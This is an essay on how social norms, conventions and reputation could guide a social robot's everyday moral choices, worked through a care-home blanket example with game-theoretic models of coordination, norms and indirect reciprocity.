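# Social norms and reputation in the moral decisions of social robots

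## What do norms and reputation have to do with a robot's choices?

A social robot is designed to interact with people and to seem to understand and respond to social behaviour. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, count a machine as a social robot if its manufacturer deliberately designed it to give that impression, whatever it can actually do. People bring to such a machine the habits they use with one another. They expect it to keep its voice down in a library, and a hospital patient with grave news does not want a cheerful reply from it. Social norms develop from expectations like these, and a robot's reputation is what onlookers come to believe about it from its conduct. For about twenty years, psychologists, roboticists and philosophers have been asking whether a robot can use norms and reputation to choose well, and whether it should.

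The closest thing to a count of social robots is *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. It reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025, with hospitality robots (mostly mobile guides, information points and telepresence machines) in second place after transport robots. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and do not separate social robots from the rest. Most of the clear examples are in elderly care. New York State's Office for the Aging has given more than 900 older people ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations by itself, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). TechRider's *Roboți dansatori oferă companie vârstnicilor din Barcelona* reports that Barcelona has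 placed 600 robots in homes and care centres, and The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes a six-month study with about 70 older people at four centres. Private buyers are also ordering companion robots. By July 2026 the Chinese maker UBTech had taken more than 13,000 pre-orders for a line of lifelike companion humanoids starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

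### A blanket in a care home

These robots mostly do small tasks, so we use a small example throughout. In the common room of a care home, Anna is cold and asks the robot for a blanket. There is one on Ben's chair, but Ben is asleep. A third resident is watching. The robot can take the blanket, wake Ben and ask him, or go to the store room for another.

The example's setting is realistic. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, report for the state-run Global Times from a Shenzhen nursing home where one robot leads tai chi, another plays Chinese chess and a third recites poetry. Fetching things is harder for current robots. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) follows a wheeled robot on trial in a New Hampshire flat, where it reminds a man with dementia to eat and drink, and calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike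 "still mostly a pipe dream". Hearing is also a problem. ICT&health's *Bredere acceptatie sociale robots vraagt meer personalisatie* reports the Dutch researcher Bob Hofstede's finding that background noise in shared living rooms often interferes with talking robots. The example therefore assumes a robot somewhat better at hearing, finding and carrying than most products on sale, to keep the focus on its choice.

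Taking the blanket is quickest, and if Ben sleeps for another hour he may never know. But people in shared rooms treat what lies on someone's chair as that person's, at least for the time being. It also matters a lot whether the blanket came from the home's linen cupboard or from Ben's daughter, who knitted it, and the robot may be unable to tell by looking. Waking Ben to ask respects his claim to the blanket but interrupts his sleep. Going to the store room lets him sleep and leaves his blanket alone, but Anna stays cold until the robot returns. That is fine if the trip takes a minute, but leaving a frail, shivering woman cold for twenty minutes is poor care.

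The third resident sees what the robot does and has to guess why. If it takes the blanket from Ben's chair, she may conclude that her own things are not safe from it, even if the blanket belonged to the home. If it leaves the room without a word, she may conclude that it ignored Anna. Saying "I'll get you one from the store room" would prevent the second mistake with almost no effort, which is a reason to treat what the robot says as part of the choice.

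The robot's choice about the blanket therefore involves ownership, consideration for a sleeping man, promptness and what the onlooker will conclude. Researchers call a situation a norm conflict when no available action satisfies every applicable norm. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, observe that the main way to settle such a conflict is to keep the more important norm and break the less important one. Every resolution therefore breaks a norm and risks disapproval and lost trust. In the blanket case, the length of the corridor determines whether the robot can satisfy every norm, and so whether this is a true norm conflict.

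### What counts as a social norm

A social norm is a rule for a kind of situation that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to follow it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the best-known precise definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule in such situations. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it and may punish those who do not. People who lose either belief no longer prefer to follow the rule. For example, a resident is following a social norm if she leaves other people's blankets alone only because everyone else does and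 because she would be criticized otherwise.

Rosero and colleagues adopt a definition of social norms by Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University and a co-author of their paper. He defines a social norm as a directive to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community demand of each other that they follow it, and enough do follow it.

The two definitions agree about the blanket but disagree in more unusual cases. Suppose every resident believes that the others would object to borrowing, but in fact nobody minds and nobody has ever complained. Bicchieri's conditions can hold because the residents have the required beliefs, even though those beliefs are false, while Malle's fail because nobody demands anything. Or suppose the residents still insist on quiet after ten but have all recently started playing the radio. Malle's second condition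 fails, so by his definition the norm no longer exists. By Bicchieri's, it may still exist even though nobody follows it, since people would go back to quiet evenings if they thought the others would.

A robot's designer has some reason to care about the difference between Bicchieri's and Malle's accounts. A robot can use cameras and microphones to gather evidence of what people do and what they scold each other for, but it has to infer the beliefs in Bicchieri's definition. Her account also describes a norm's followers by their preferences, and it is far from clear that a robot has preferences. Malle's conditions concern what a community does and demands, so we can ask whether a robot's behaviour fits a norm without first settling what goes on inside the robot. But a robot that tracks only behaviour will miss cases where everyone is mistaken about what everyone else thinks.

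Personal preferences and conventions are easy to confuse with social norms. A personal preference doesn't depend on what other people do or expect. In an example from Coggins and Steinert, someone who greets people by waving both arms wildly is expressing a preference, though the gesture might become a norm if others adopted it and began to expect it. A convention is one of several workable patterns that each person follows because the others do. If residents with walking frames keep to the right in the corridor, a newcomer has reason to do the same because everyone else does, even though keeping left would work equally well. Conventions often acquire normative expectations later, when people start to complain at anyone on the wrong side.

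A moral norm is one whose breach people treat as wrong, not just odd or impolite. The strength of their reaction is one clue to the difference. Malle argued in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that children learn to tell strict rules from mere conveniences by watching how severely others respond to a breach. It is only a clue, since people can also react fiercely to the wrong clothes at a funeral. Bicchieri distinguishes moral norms by motive. She holds that a moral commitment is, at least in principle, unconditional, so someone who thinks stealing is wrong will not start stealing because the neighbours have. The same act can be impolite in one situation and morally wrong in another. Waking Ben is slightly rude on most afternoons, but worse than rude if he has been in pain all night and has just fallen asleep.

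Unlike all of these, law is written down and enforced by institutions. Social norms are rarely either. The people nearby enforce them, and Coggins and Steinert note that this enforcement ranges from a disapproving look to physical violence. Ben might object to someone borrowing a blanket for an hour, but a court is unlikely to get involved.

A norm can meet both of Malle's conditions and still be wrong. Suppose the staff of this home routinely take blankets from residents with advanced dementia, who will not complain, and chide new colleagues for wasting time on the walk to the store room. Enough people follow the practice and enough people demand it, but it is still a shabby way to treat Ben. Coggins and Steinert complain that much of the work on norm-following robots moves from what a group expects to what is right, and they point out that people often obey norms that conflict with their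 own ethical views. Malle's Robohub article gives some support to their complaint, because he writes there that a robot should obviously learn the norms of its community. That is hard to fault as an account of where the learning has to start, but it gives the robot no way to object to what it has learned.

### What norms and reputation do

One reason for a robot to follow norms, rather than work out in each case what would do the most good, is that norms help the people who share them. The Robohub article lists three uses: guidance, since a person who knows the norm knows how to act; predictability, since everyone can tell roughly what will happen next; and coordination, since the norm settles who does which task.

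Most obviously, norms can guide a robot's choices. A robot that has the norm against taking other people's things does not need to work out from scratch how much Ben would mind. Generations of people have learned that sleepers object to losing their blankets, and the norm reflects that experience. This is useful to a robot that is poor at judging people's feelings, but less so in situations the norm never fitted.

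Predictability helps both people and robots. Ben can fall asleep because he expects to find his things where he left them. If the robot took blankets whenever it calculated that it should, he would have to guard them, even if every calculation were correct. Malle argues that human behaviour looks wildly variable from outside, yet people predict each other fairly well because they attribute beliefs and desires to one another and because norms narrow what anyone is likely to do. A robot that understood both these mental states and norms would be better at anticipating the people around it, and so safer among them.

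Coordination concerns the division of labour. If fetching blankets is the robot's job, the nurse can stay with someone who needs her. But if the nurse believes it is the robot's job and the robot's program leaves it to the nurse, Anna stays cold even though nobody intends to neglect her. A rule about who does what helps only if the others rely on the same rule. Game theorists have a precise account of how shared rules prevent this kind of confusion.

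Reputation matters because the same people meet repeatedly. An agent's reputation is what third parties believe about it from its past conduct, whether they saw that conduct or heard about it. It includes the belief that the third resident forms while watching the robot, and the belief her son forms when she tells him about it on the telephone. Anna's opinion of the robot after it has served her well or badly comes from direct experience instead. People tend to help those they know have helped others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. Reputation therefore brings people rewards and penalties, which give them a reason to keep norms even when the person they could wrong is asleep.

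Reputation is less closely tied to a robot's choices than to a person's. As far as anyone knows, a bad reputation does not hurt a robot. It can still affect what the robot is able to do, because a resident who distrusts it may refuse its help or keep it out of her room. It is also unclear whose reputation suffers. The third resident may hold the episode against this one machine, every robot of the same model, or the home that bought it.

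### Everyday choices and famous dilemmas

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. Its simplest products are old, such as Malle's example of an iron that switches itself off after a while. The iron's designer foresaw the danger and built in the response. Malle argues that nobody can do that for a robot in a common room, because human behaviour is too varied to prepare a response to each case, so the robot must make some decisions itself. Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz examine what abilities it would need for that in their work on moral competence.

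Public discussion of such decisions tends to focus on life-and-death cases. In the most famous dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The Robohub article opens with a cancer patient begging for morphine while the doctor is away, and with a rescue robot that must choose between two voices under the rubble. But one of its notes mentions a more ordinary problem that the roboticist AJung Moon has studied, which is what a delivery robot should do when a person wants the lift it needs. Moon's research found this problem quite complex, and it is much closer to a social robot's everyday work.

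The trolley case is a misleading model of that day because it has only two options, the results of both are certain, and no one can ask a question. With the blanket, much of the skill lies in noticing that the store room exists, that the chair is Ben's and that somebody is watching. The robot can also ask Anna how cold she is or call a nurse. The death of the man on the side track can't be undone, but if the robot makes the wrong choice about the blanket, it can bring it back and apologise.

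The trolley problem also involves a single choice among strangers, whereas a robot's small choices repeat and become a policy that people learn to rely on or fear. According to Origo, ElliQ users in New York interact with their robots 41 times a day on average, which for 900 users makes nearly 37,000 exchanges a day. Few of those involve a moral question, but a bad habit that appeared in even one exchange per thousand would still occur dozens of times a day.

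Philosophers have good reason to use simplified cases, which let them test one principle while holding everything else constant. Care robots do sometimes face grave choices, such as how to respond to a request for morphine. But a choice can be hard even when no one's life is at stake. In a story Rosero and colleagues wrote for their study, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her household robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and she cannot remember it. The truth may bring the grief back, and if the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again. It tells her that he will be home soon. People who read the story online generally approved of the lie, though they did not have to live with hearing it repeated.

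## How do norms help people coordinate?

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor of the care home. If both step to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass. Otherwise they block each other and have to try again. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, because what is good for one player is equally good for the other. If passing is worth 1 to each and a block is worth 0, there are two equally good outcomes, and nothing in the corridor gives them a reason to choose one over the other.

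Anna and the nurse coming towards her can't settle which side to take just by reasoning about each other. Anna wants to go right if the nurse will go right. The nurse will go right if she expects Anna to, so Anna must work out what the nurse expects, which depends in turn on what the nurse thinks Anna expects. The philosopher David Lewis traced this chain through several levels in *Convention* (1969). Every level rests on a further belief about what someone expects, and reasoning alone never supplies the first one. People who are rational and expect each other to be rational will find the solution when a problem has only one good one, but they can still fail to coordinate when it has two. If Anna and the nurse each pick a side at random, they pass half the time, and one time in four they block each other twice in a row. If both keep right, they always pass, but the rule's only merit is that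 both of them follow it.

A shared rule also helps when two people want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each values meeting at his own favourite at 2, meeting at the other's favourite at 1, and not meeting at 0. Suppose each chooses at random, going to his own favourite two times in three. Neither can do better given what the other is doing, yet they meet on only four evenings in nine and average 2/3 each. If they let a single coin toss decide for both of them, they always meet and average 3/2 each. Even someone who always gave in and met the other at the other's favourite would get 1, which is more than the 2/3 he averages when they choose separately.

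The robot and the nurse are in a similar position when each leaves the blanket to the other. Even an arbitrary rule, such as "the robot answers calls from even-numbered rooms", would spare Anna the wait, as long as the nurse knows about it.

### What makes a rule a convention

On Lewis's account, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when the people in a recurring situation all conform to it, expect each other to conform, and want everyone to conform provided nearly everyone does. They must have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the account as arguably still the received view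 in philosophy.

Critics have attacked almost every clause of the definition, and two of their objections, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bear on machines. The first is from Tyler Burge, who denies that people need to know of an alternative to follow a convention. The members of an isolated society may believe that theirs is the only possible language and still speak it by convention. If Burge is right, a robot that has only ever been told to "keep right" may be able to take part in the convention without knowing that keeping left would also have worked.

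Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis leaves out the sense that people ought to conform. Lewis's answer is that once a convention is in place, others expect and prefer me to conform, and conforming suits me as well, so they will tend to reproach or distrust me if I don't. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, and that people could in principle follow a convention without scolding anybody. That tendency is enough to matter for a robot in a corridor. If it keeps left where people keep right, residents will probably come to see it as badly behaved, even if it never touches anyone.

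### When cheating pays

Keeping to the right is easy because nobody gains by breaking the rule. Most social norms are harder to keep. Suppose Anna and Ben share a kitchen, and each can clean up after cooking or leave a mess. Both prefer a clean kitchen to a filthy one, but each would most like the other to do all the cleaning. If both clean, each gets a payoff of 2. If both leave a mess, each gets 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ben is better off leaving his mess whatever Anna does, and the same is true for her. So they both leave a mess and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

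Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the game by changing the players' utilities. She gives the formula in an appendix to *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. A player's utility is her ordinary payoff minus k times a loss. The loss is the largest that any breach of the norm causes to someone other than the violator, measured against what the person harmed would have had if everyone had complied. The number k, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. In the kitchen example, a breach leaves the one who cleaned with 0 instead of 2, so the loss is 2.

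| What the two do | Ben's payoff without the norm | Ben's payoff with the norm | The same if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben leaves a mess, Anna cleans | 3 | 3 − 2k | 1 |
| Ben cleans, Anna leaves a mess | 0 | 0 − 2k | −2 |
| Both leave a mess | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has no deduction because the norm requires each of them to cooperate only with someone who cooperates. If Anna cleans, Ben now gets 2 for cleaning and 3 − 2k for leaving a mess, so he prefers to clean when k is greater than 1/2. If Anna leaves a mess, he still does better to leave one too. When both of them have a k above 1/2, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only their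 own choice. In one both clean, and in the other neither does.

Bicchieri takes sensitivity to a norm to include disliking being wronged, so the deduction applies to the victim as well as the culprit. Ben's payoff when he cleans alone therefore drops from 0 to −2k. If he thinks Anna will clean with probability p, he should clean only when p is greater than 1/2 + 1/(4k). When k is 1, he needs to be more than 75% sure that she will clean. However large k is, p must be above 1/2, so caring a great deal about the norm never makes him clean for someone he expects to cheat.

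Bicchieri points to experimental games in which players can contribute to a common pot. Many contribute at first, but contributions collapse once players realise that others are cheating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a hypothetical example on a larger scale, in which a band of thieves moves into an honest community. After a while nobody expects honesty, and honest people lose their reason to be honest. People don't have to calculate to behave this way. Bicchieri calls her account a rational reconstruction and thinks that people mostly follow norms as unreflective defaults, until a breach makes them notice what they had been expecting.

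If Ben shares the kitchen with a robot, his deduction still depends on the loss he causes to someone else. If he does not think a robot can lose anything, the deduction is zero and leaving the mess to the robot is worth the full 3, so the norm does not influence him, however decent he is. It may influence him again if he notices that the robot now reaches Anna late because it is scrubbing his pans, since that loss falls on a person.

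A designer could give the robot Bicchieri's full formula, or could keep the deduction for the robot's own breaches and drop the one for being wronged. With the same payoffs, the second robot would clean whenever it thought the probability that Ben would clean was above 1/(2k). With k at 2, that threshold is 25%, compared with 62.5% for the full formula. The more forgiving robot gets cooperation started in more kitchens, but it also cleans up after more people who take advantage of it. In a care home, it seems to me better to clean up after too many people than too few, at least until the cleaning keeps the robot from more important work.

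### Which side the onlookers take

So far the norm has affected the two people in the game, but quarrels also draw in bystanders. In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban propose that moral judgement exists mainly for the bystanders' benefit, because condemning wrongdoers helps them choose the same side as each other.

Suppose Ben wakes to find his blanket around Anna's shoulders, and the two start to argue in front of ten residents. Anyone who joins in would rather be on the larger side. The quarrel may be long and bitter for everyone if the residents split five against five, but it ends at once if all ten back the same person. The residents are therefore in a coordination game, much like the one in the corridor.

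The onlookers could all back whoever has the higher status. That would keep the peace among them, but DeScioli and Kurzban point out that it would let high-status people exploit everyone else. They could each back their own friends, but Anna and Ben have different friends, so the onlookers would probably split. Their remaining option is to side against whoever has done a certain kind of thing, such as taking an object from another person's chair. Everyone who knows the rule and saw the act will reach the same verdict. The rule favours Ben this week but goes against him next week, when he walks off with Anna's cup, so nobody gains permanent power over the rest.

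Two predictions follow. The first is that people will at least claim to judge impartially. If a rule made an exception for friends, each resident would side with her own friends and the group would divide again. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, had already criticized evolutionary theories for concentrating on conscience, which restrains one's own conduct, and neglecting the condemnation of others. In their view, an impartial rule is useful for condemning others, even if it inconveniences the person who has to obey it.

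The other prediction is that people will judge acts partly apart from their intended benefits. DeScioli (2015), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, argues that this focus on actions over intended consequences is hard to explain if morality evolved for cooperation. It is easier to explain if onlookers need something they can all see in order to coordinate. Ten people are much more likely to agree that the robot took Ben's blanket than on whether Anna's warmth was worth more than Ben's annoyance. So even if a robot has an excellent reason to take the blanket, onlookers will probably judge the taking first.

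DeScioli offers further evidence in a passage quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The side-taking hypothesis* (2014). Children are kind before they make adult-like moral judgements, and they still lie and steal after they begin to make them. Adults often care more about appearing moral than about acting on their own judgements. This shows that condemnation, kindness and good behaviour can each occur without the others. It is weaker support for side-taking in particular, because anyone who thinks morality is largely about reputation would expect the same hypocrisy. The theory also does not by itself explain why so many moral rules concern harm, sharing and theft. Any rule that everyone knew and could see applied would lead onlookers to take the same side, even a rule against wearing green.

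### Fair partners and seven kinds of cooperation

The rival theories are strongest on the content of norms. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, trace fairness to partner choice. People who can choose their partners will leave one who takes too much, while someone who always accepts too little does worse than they could elsewhere. Over time this favours people who share the costs and benefits of joint work in a way that both sides can accept. The theory also separates morality from other kinds of cooperation. Parents and friends favour their own, whereas fairness is owed to any partner.

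Experiments with money give this some support. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, review studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. People routinely refuse unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. When researchers remove the right to refuse, proposers still give away about 28% of the money on average, which is generous for people who could keep everything but well short of half. The result is consistent with two explanations. Supporters of partner choice can say that people bring fair habits into the laboratory from a life in which partners can leave, while Bicchieri could say that they are following a default norm.

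The psychologist Felix Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, is sympathetic to the theory but thinks it misses that human fairness characteristically involves setting merit aside to help those in need. In the blanket example, Anna has contributed nothing to Ben's comfort and may never do so, yet nearly everyone in the room would say that she has a claim on somebody's help because she is shivering.

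Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, treat morality as a collection of solutions to the different problems of cooperation that game theorists and biologists have identified. They list seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predict that people everywhere will regard these as good. In the ethnographic records of 60 societies, they found only positive judgements of the seven, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region. Earlier surveys were consistent with this, though they weren't designed to test the prediction. One found that 70 of 84 cultures recognised private property.

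The last item on the list explains why the blanket on Ben's chair matters. Two people who both want it can fight or back down. If a fight would cost each of them more than the blanket is worth, both gain from the rule "whoever has it keeps it, and the other backs down". The economist Robert Sugden uses this rule against Lewis, because it is arbitrary and stable but is not a convention in Lewis's sense. Ben wants other people to back down and has no wish to do so himself. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with payoffs that do not quite work, since in its table a person who fights an owner still does better than one who backs down.)

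Curry and colleagues have the broadest evidence of the three camps, but it concerns which behaviour people praise. It does much less to explain why people condemn strangers on behalf of other strangers, which is DeScioli and Kurzban's question, so the two theories can largely both be true. They conflict over rank and loyalty. Side-taking is supposed to free onlookers from siding with the powerful or with their friends, but Curry and colleagues' list of seven includes both deference to superiors and loyalty to one's group. If people in most societies do think it good to defer to superiors, moral judgement has not freed them from status as thoroughly as DeScioli and Kurzban suggest.

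### Predictable robots and bad rules

All of these accounts give a robot some reason to do what people expect, even when it can see a better option. In the corridor, that reason can be strong. Suppose a resident with a walking frame gains 1 if she walks on and the robot keeps right, loses 9 if she walks on and it cuts across her path, and gets 0 if she stops and waits. She should walk on only if she is more than 90% sure that the robot will keep right. Lewis gives examples with the same threshold, in which a failed attempt at coordination loses far more than a successful one gains.

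Suppose a robot keeps right in 85 meetings out of 100 and cuts across in the other 15, when its sensors show that the way is clear and it will save time. It may be correct every time, but the resident can't see its calculations. An 85% chance that it will keep right is not enough for her, so she stops all 100 times. She loses 100 points that she would have kept with a robot that always kept right. Each of the 15 short cuts would have to be worth nearly 7 points to make up for that, which is a lot for a few seconds saved.

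A robot should break the norm of keeping right if, for example, someone has fallen on that side of the corridor. It can also tell a resident what to expect without a standing rule, by saying "I'm passing on your left", but many residents won't hear it. Nor does a robot have to follow a human norm to be predictable. It could stop whenever a person approached, but a visitor would need a few meetings to learn this, whereas she already knows about keeping right. How much this matters in a real corridor depends on how quickly people learn a robot's habits, which can't be worked out from game theory.

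A rule can coordinate people perfectly and still be a bad one. In one of Lewis's examples, two people can meet at any of three places, which are worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to each of them. If they have settled on the third, both would be better off at the first, but neither gains by going there alone. Bicchieri says there are lots of bad equilibria, and people don't necessarily abandon a rule because it is harmful. Corruption, for example, can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, cite Kenneth Arrow's models of discrimination, in which social norms keep employers from hiring members of a racial group even though hiring them would be profitable.

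A robot that follows a bad rule gives everyone else one more reason to conform to it. Suppose the residents of a care home have always kept left in the corridor, although the only handrail is on the right. A robot that kept right on its own would only run into people. The staff can fix this by naming a day on which everyone changes sides. One update can switch all the robots overnight, but a resident who missed the announcement will still keep left the next morning, so the robots should stop for anyone who comes towards them during the first few weeks.

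## How does reputation keep norms in force?

In Bicchieri's account of the shared kitchen, Ben cleans up only if he cares about the norm and expects Anna to clean too. Reputation can give him a reason to clean even if he doesn't care about the norm. If other residents hear that he leaves his pans for Anna, they may be less willing to help him, although he has never wronged them.

### Helping people who have helped others

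Researchers study this kind of indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. The recipient has no chance to return the favour, so a donor who thought only about this meeting would always refuse.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an image score that everyone could see. The score started at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player helped only recipients whose scores met that player's own threshold. In one of their computer simulations, 100 players took part in an average of 2.5 games each per generation. Each act of help added 1 to the recipient's payoff and took 0.1 from the helper's,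 and players left offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or more. Players using it helped newcomers but refused anyone whose refusals outnumbered their acts of help.

Cooperation was less secure when offspring occasionally mutated. Discriminating players drove out refusers, who never helped. Players who helped everyone then gradually became more common, since few refusers were left to exploit them, which let the refusers return. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation holds up better when refusers try to invade more often, presumably because frequent invasions stop indiscriminate helpers from becoming common.

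It takes only two lines of algebra to work out how well people need to know each other. Suppose each person is a donor once and a recipient once, and everyone helps unless they know that the recipient is a refuser. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. A helper pays c and receives b, so she ends up with b − c. Someone who never helps pays nothing, and receives b only from donors who don't know about him, so he gets (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays better if

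b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

Suppose a helper loses 1 point by fetching a blanket and the person who is cold gains 4. Helping leaves someone better off than refusing only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than a quarter of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper gets 3 points and a refuser gets 2. If they know it only a fifth of the time, the refuser gets 3.2 and the helper still gets 3.

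The derivation assumes that people give strangers the benefit of the doubt, that intended help never fails, and that there is always another round. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) gives a version without the last two assumptions. If there is a 90% chance of another round and 5% of intended help fails, the threshold in the blanket example rises from 25% to about 29%. A care home is probably well above this threshold because the same people see each other every day and talk about each other, but a hospital waiting room is probably below it.

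### Do people reward generous strangers?

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the idea on eight groups of ten Swiss students, although one group seems to have been a person short. Each student played under a pseudonym for six rounds, once as donor and once as recipient in each. A donor could give up 2 francs to give the recipient 4. Before deciding, the donor could see every choice the recipient had made as a donor, and knew that the recipient could not repay the gift. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

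With these payoffs, c/b is 2/4, so donors needed to know a recipient's reputation more than half the time. After the first round they always knew it. If every donor had refused everyone with a bad record, a helpful student would have made 2 francs a round and a lone refuser would soon have made nothing.

Real donors were less strict than that, so meeting the condition did not guarantee that generosity would pay. A gift of 2 francs pays for itself only if it increases what the giver later receives by at least 2 francs on average, which is half of a 4-franc gift. A gift in the last round could not earn anything back. A student who gave in the first round had five more chances to receive, so to break even, the gift had to raise the chance of being helped by 10 percentage points each time.

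Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in London, who could give up 50 pence so that someone else got £2. Recipients who got money scored 0.92 above the average for their group and round, while those who were refused scored 0.46 below it. Reputation influenced donors only loosely, and many refused people with high scores or gave to people with low ones.

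Generosity did not pay in either experiment. In London, people who gave more often ended up with less money. This was partly bad luck, because the computer chose roles at random and some people had more chances to give and fewer to receive. Russell and colleagues also think that twelve rounds were too few for generosity to be repaid. *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) found that generosity to strangers did pay, but only when people could punish unhelpful strangers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people reward a generous record, but much weaker evidence that such rewards are enough to keep a selfish person generous.

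### Refusing to help a cheat

Image scoring is flawed because it penalises residents for refusing to help someone who never helps others. Suppose another resident, Carl, never helps anyone, and asks Ben for a favour. If Ben refuses, he loses a point, just as he would for refusing Anna. A resident who looks only at scores may then refuse to help Ben, and lose a point herself. Ben can avoid this by helping Carl, but if everyone does that, Carl has no reason to change. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* also reviews theoretical work in which image scoring fails to stabilise cooperation once people sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

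The economist Robert Sugden had already suggested a remedy in the 1980s. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Ben can then refuse Carl without harming his own reputation. This is an assessment rule, which onlookers use to turn an observed act into a good or bad reputation. The table compares a simplified form of image scoring, where only the last act counts, with two rules that also consider the recipient's reputation.

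| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge someone who helps a recipient with a bad reputation. If Anna fetches Carl a blanket, she keeps her good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging, because she has rewarded a cheat. Stern judging would be a bad rule for blankets in a care home, since Carl gets as cold as anyone else. It makes more sense for favours that people can do without.

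An assessment rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation. It then has to cover eight situations, since a good or bad donor can either help or refuse a good or bad recipient. Each situation can be judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all of them and found eight, now called the "leading eight", that could sustain cooperation if everyone used the same one.

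Sigmund explains that under all eight rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. That settles five of the eight possible situations. The remaining three are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient. Each can earn either a good or a bad reputation, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. These exclude image scoring but include simple standing and stern judging, which both have the odd consequence that Carl can regain his good name by refusing to help another cheater.

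Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result means that once everyone judges by one of the eight rules, a few people who choose whom to help in some other way will do worse. It doesn't mean that people who judge by a different rule will do worse. In a population Sigmund considers, where some people judge by simple standing and others by stern judging, neither rule has an advantage.

People don't seem to judge each other as carefully as judging by standing would require. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, put a secretly instructed player who always refused to help into each of 23 groups. Players judging by standing would forgive anyone who turned this player down, but the others penalised such refusals nearly as often as image scoring predicts. Those who turned the player down seem to have expected this, because they made up for it by helping others more.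 A later experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels is harder to use as evidence because reviewers disagree about it. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, counts it as similar to his own result, while Russell and colleagues count it as evidence for standing.

Milinski thinks people use the cruder rule because it needs less information. To know whether Ben's refusal was justified, an onlooker has to know whether Carl deserved help, which depends on whom Carl had refused, and so on through earlier refusals. One missing event can leave her unable to decide. If she instead keeps a running score and Ben is at +15, she can miss several events and still be fairly sure that he is helpful. Sigmund cites eBay, where a simple record of customers' satisfaction supports a high level of honesty, even though it ignores the reputations of the customers who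 leave the ratings.

### When onlookers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about who is good. In a real common room, people see different events and sometimes misread them. Suppose one onlooker saw Ben refuse Anna and now thinks badly of him, while another missed it and still thinks well of him. The nurse then refuses Ben a favour. Under either simple standing or stern judging, the first onlooker thinks the nurse was right and the second thinks she was wrong, so they now disagree about the nurse as well as Ben.

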